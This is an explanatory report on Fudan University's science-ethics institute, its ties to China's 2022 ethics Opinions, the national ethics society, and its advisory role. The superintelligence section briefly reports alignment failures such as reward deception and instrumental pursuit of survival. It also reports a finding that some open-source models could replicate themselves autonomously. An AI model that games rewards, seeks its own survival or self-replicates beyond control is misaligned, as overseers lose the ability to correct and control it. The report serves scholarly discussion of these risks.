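Some of the founders' 2022 language came from the Opinions, including the hope of contributing "Chinese wisdom" to global governance. The founders went further than the policy in talking about discourse. Neither "discourse power" nor "discourse system" appears in CSET's translation of the Opinions, which refer instead to joining international discussions and helping to write rules.

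The English overview contains neither term. It refers to strengthening "China's voice", and mentions an ethics system with Chinese characteristics only when describing the Opinions. Elsewhere, it still stays close to the policy. It opens with the "regulatory conflicts, social risks, and ethical dilemmas" that new technology brings, almost the same list as in clause V.3 of the Opinions.

The institute does not seem to have given up its national aims after 2022. In January 2026, Fudan's personnel office still described it, in Chinese and English side by side, as building an academic and discourse system with Chinese characteristics. The softer wording therefore seems to be for foreign visitors to the institute's website, while people applying for a postdoctoral post at Fudan see the national version in either language.

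A description for a Danish audience falls between the two. It accompanied a March 2025 webinar at the University of Southern Denmark (SDU) by Zhu Linfan, a Fudan researcher. The SDU Center for AI Ethics' *Technology Ethics and Cultural Perspectives* describes the institute as aiming to contribute China's perspective and enhance the country's role in global ethical governance.

Small differences in English wording may also come from translation. Two Fudan websites reported on a speech that Wang Jinzhan of CAST gave in November 2025. Fudan University's *Ethics for an Intelligent Future* says he wanted to enhance China's "discourse power", while *Ethics in the AI Era* says he wanted to enhance its "international voice".

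The research fields have changed more clearly. The institute started with global health ethics and the ethics of digital technology and AI. The English overview lists AI ethics, biomedical ethics, neurotechnology ethics and the "digitalization of ethics". Global health, which includes questions of fairness between countries, is no longer on the list, though the personnel office still listed it in 2026. The Danish page lists environmental ethics instead of the digitalization of ethics. Wang Guoyu's Fudan faculty page also lists environmental ethics as a research area, so the list may partly depend on who writes it and whose work they have in mind.

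The institute does not define "digitalization of ethics", but the term probably covers digital tools for doing and teaching ethics, such as the Mirror review software. Wang also co-wrote a 2026 article on teaching applied ethics with thought experiments in virtual reality. If so, the institute now builds technology as well as studying it, an addition that neither its founders nor the Opinions called for.

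### The four priorities

The institute has four strategic priorities, and each has a counterpart in the Opinions.

| Priority | Closest clause of the Opinions | A documented result | Who is behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research platform | IV.4, on theoretical and forward-looking research | The journal *Technoethics Inquiry* | The institute |
| "Ethics+" training | VI.1, on ethics education and specialists | Three cohorts of master's students in applied ethics | The School of Philosophy, with the institute's support |
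| International cooperation | IV.4, on international discussions and rules | A Sino-Swiss dialogue in September 2025 | The institute, the School and Swissnex |
| Policy advice | IV.1, on norms for life science, medicine and AI | Guidelines on medical AI that the science ministry accepted | The institute |

**Research.** Wang is the editor-in-chief of *Technoethics Inquiry* (科技伦理研究). Its call for papers appears on the institute's website beside a lecture notice, *《Decolonising Global Bioethics in the Context of Asia's Rise》讲座通知* (2025). These facts show that the journal exists as a project but are little evidence of its quality or influence. A more substantial early result is the *Handbook of Ethics in AI-Assisted Medical Imaging*, which the institute released at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2023. It covers the subject from basic concepts to daily practice.

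Fudan's newspaper introduced "Ethics+" (伦理+) in 2022 as the pairing of ethics with medicine, life science, AI, or "X". Jiao Yang wanted the institute to train people with expertise in more than one field, an aim closer to the science ministry's 2021 draft than to the final Opinions. The institute also wants to set up training bases for professionals and an ethics education platform for the public, which would match clauses VI.2 and VI.3 of the Opinions.

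**International cooperation.** The institute has organised two Sino-Swiss dialogues with Swissnex in China, part of Switzerland's network for promoting science abroad. Fudan University's *Tech & Ethics II* (2025) announced the second, on gene editing, medical AI, brain-computer interfaces and behavioural design. Swissnex also names the institute as a co-organiser. The institute has hosted a conference on AI ethics with scholars from countries including the United States, Germany, Austria and Russia. Wang has co-edited *AI Ethics – A Cross-Cultural Dialogue* with the philosophers Carl Mitcham and Alfred Nordmann.

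All this fits the part of clause IV.4 about international discussion. The clause also mentions drafting international rules, which academic conferences rarely do. Wang's position on CAST's committee for United Nations consultations is closer to that work, but it is her own role rather than an activity of the institute.

The institute reports that the science ministry "formally accepted" its *Ethical Guidelines for AI in Medical Research and Clinical Practice*. The phrase could mean that the ministry adopted the guidelines or only that it received them. The institute has also published recommendations on AI governance and the regulation of large language models in *Reference for Policy Decision* (决策参考).

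In August 2026 the ministry published narrower guidelines, *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引*, on research into AI for medical imaging. The guidelines require written consent from participants, who may later withdraw it, and leave the final diagnosis to a doctor. An ethics committee can waive consent for older, anonymised images whose providers have already signed a consent form. Researchers must test their algorithms across different devices, hospitals and groups of people. They must also label synthetic images as synthetic and may not use them to exaggerate a model's performance. Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) adds that the rules are meant to reduce errors from unbalanced training samples.

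These guidelines are what clause IV.1 calls for, and they list the Opinions as a reference. But their named author is the medical ethics subcommittee of the national ethics commission, and they do not mention the institute. The institute's work may well have influenced the text, since Wang sits on that subcommittee and her institute had published a handbook on the same subject three years earlier. These are probably not the guidelines that the ministry "accepted". Those have a different title and a wider scope, and the institute had already listed them by May 2026.

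The four priorities leave out most of the Opinions. None of them concerns approving projects, supervising high-risk research or punishing violations, although Mirror helps committees with project approval. The institute also promises, under policy advice, to support Shanghai's digital economy, a local aim with no basis in the Opinions.

### The China Society for Science and Technology Ethics

Fudan's closest link to the Opinions is the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics (中国科技伦理学会), a separate organisation from the Institute. Clause III.3 called for the society, and CAST and Fudan spent nearly three years preparing it.

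On 15 December 2023, experts met at Fudan to discuss how to build the Society. According to Fudan University (2023), CAST and Fudan signed their memorandum on preparing it the same day, and vice-president Wang Yuanyuan signed for Fudan. The next day, more than 150 experts attended a forum there on the theory and practice of science ethics in China. CAST supported the forum, Fudan hosted it, and the institute organised it with the School of Philosophy and CAST's National Academy of Innovation Strategy.

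This was probably the first in a series, since Fudan called its November 2025 forum the third. The same three bodies organised the 2025 forum, but the Society, still "preparatory", was now the host. More than 400 scholars and students attended. Wang Jinzhan called in his speech for faster progress in setting up the Society, which suggests that CAST found the preparations slow. Neither partner has explained the delay.

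The Society held its founding meeting at Fudan on 27 November 2026, four years and eight months after the Opinions. Xinhua's *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立* (2026) quotes the clause in the Opinions that called for the Society. CAST supervises the Society, and Fudan houses its secretariat. The first president is Mei Hong, a computer scientist at Peking University. He and Wang Guoyu had probably worked together before the Opinions, since her publications include a 2021 article on the ethics of the digital world with a co-author listed as "H. Mei".

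Wang Jinzhan described the Society's founding as a concrete step in carrying out a decision of the Party's central leadership, according to Liu's *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026). He had given much the same reason for CAST's support of the institute in 2022, but the Opinions call for the Society by name and do not call for an institute. The Society's plans also follow the Opinions closely. It will advise on norms, policies and laws, and take part in international discussions and rule-making, according to Gao's *中国科技伦理学会成立 梅宏院士担任首任理事长* (2026).

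The institute played a limited part in this. CAST and Fudan signed the memorandum, and CAST pressed for the founding. The institute helped to organise at least two of the forums, and Wang Guoyu chaired the keynote session and gave the closing speech in 2023. In their reports on the founding, Xinhua, Liu and Gao place the secretariat at Fudan but do not mention the institute. No public source confirms that the institute houses the secretariat, though it would be the obvious place.

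The Society and the institute may now compete for the same work. Fudan's president, Jin Li, hoped the Society would become a platform for academic exchange, a think tank, a place to train specialists and a bridge to other countries. These roles are nearly the same as the institute's four priorities. But the Society is a national membership body that can bring together researchers from many universities, while the institute has a small staff who can do the research themselves.

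### Superintelligence

Neither the Opinions nor the institute's mission statements mention superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Yang Qingfeng, the institute's specialist in data and AI ethics, did the most to bring the subject into its work. On 26 April 2025 he moderated a session on "ultraintelligent machines" at the Shanghai Forum, an annual conference at Fudan, and presented a report on superintelligence.

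Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity's Future* (2025) reports that the speakers disagreed sharply. Liu Yongmou, a philosopher at Renmin University, called research on superintelligence a "dangerous fantasy". He regarded artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) as a marketing ploy by lightly regulated technology firms. He said that relying on it to solve existing problems would be "like extinguishing fire with gunpowder", because nobody yet knows how it would behave. He wanted limits on AI's growth and a focus on applications that people can control.

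Yang, by contrast, argued that superintelligence was turning from an imaginary issue into a practical one, and proposed handling it through "contractual ethics". Such a contract would need a way to hold a superintelligence to its terms, and Fudan's account of his talk does not describe one.

Young E. Rhee of Dongguk University in South Korea questioned the common argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous because it could have almost any goal and might eliminate people for the sake of efficiency, without being hostile to them. Rhee replied that goals come from a being's lived experience, not from abstract programming. Even if Rhee is right, this is only partly reassuring, because an AI whose goals came from its experience could still pick up harmful ones from its training or surroundings.

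Yan Hongxiu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University looked at alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match human ones. She listed four ways in which it can fail:

- defects in the training models
- "reward deception", in which a system earns its reward without doing what its makers intended
- goals that carry over wrongly to new situations
- instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources or their own survival

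Fudan reported a consensus that superintelligence requires global collaboration across disciplines. People could agree with that whether they think superintelligence is a fantasy or imminent, so the consensus did not settle the dispute between Liu and Yang.

At the November 2025 forum, Yang Min, a Fudan professor, reported that 11 of 32 open-source language models his team had tested could already replicate themselves autonomously. He presented this as an early warning that people could lose control of AI. His work fits clause V.3 of the Opinions, on monitoring new risks, but the institute's part was to help organise the forum. The institute's own work on advanced AI fits the "forward-looking research" of clause IV.4, and so far seems to depend heavily on one senior researcher.

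### Advising the state and judging its policy

The founders saw no conflict between scholarship and service to the state. Jiao asked the institute for both theoretical breakthroughs and evidence that the Party and the state could use in making ethical norms and laws. Fudan would build it under CAST's "guidance and support". The founders spoke of autonomy from foreign concepts but did not promise independence from the government. The current English overview calls the institute an "open" think tank but does not promise that independence either.

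Closeness to government has advantages. Officials are more likely to listen to advisers they know, and an adviser who sits on a national subcommittee can correct a bad draft before it becomes a rule. Outside critics usually have to wait until the rule is public.

The institute's ties to policymakers would make it difficult for it to judge whether the rules work. It would be assessing its own co-founder, CAST, which helped issue the review rules of 2023 and 2026. The science ministry, which runs the secretariat of the national commission, also funds some of the institute's research. Wang would often be assessing policies she had helped to shape.

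In press coverage of the imaging guidelines, Liu (2026), in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*, quoted three experts, all favourable. The article identified Wang as a member of the subcommittee that wrote the guidelines. Zhang Jun, who called them a key step forward, heads radiology at a hospital affiliated with Fudan. Qu Jingjing works at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, one of the institute's partners. Their praise may be deserved, but it is not an outside assessment. The guidelines require researchers to disclose any interest that might affect their objectivity, and advisers who comment on policy could reasonably do the same.

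The institute gives a platform to people who disagree with each other, as the debate on superintelligence showed. But Liu Yongmou mostly attacked technology companies there, which is easier in China than criticising a central policy. Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, came closer to criticising the policy at the Society's first annual conference. She argued that science ethics has plenty of consensus but too little action, because its principles lack concrete standards for measuring compliance. She was criticising the whole field, but her argument also applies to an institute whose founders put theory first.

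The institute can probably do both jobs when the question is how to carry out the policy, for example how a committee should review medical AI. It is in a much weaker position to say that the policy has failed or that a rule should be repealed. It would show its independence convincingly if its researchers published a study that found serious faults in a rule that CAST had issued or Wang had helped to write.
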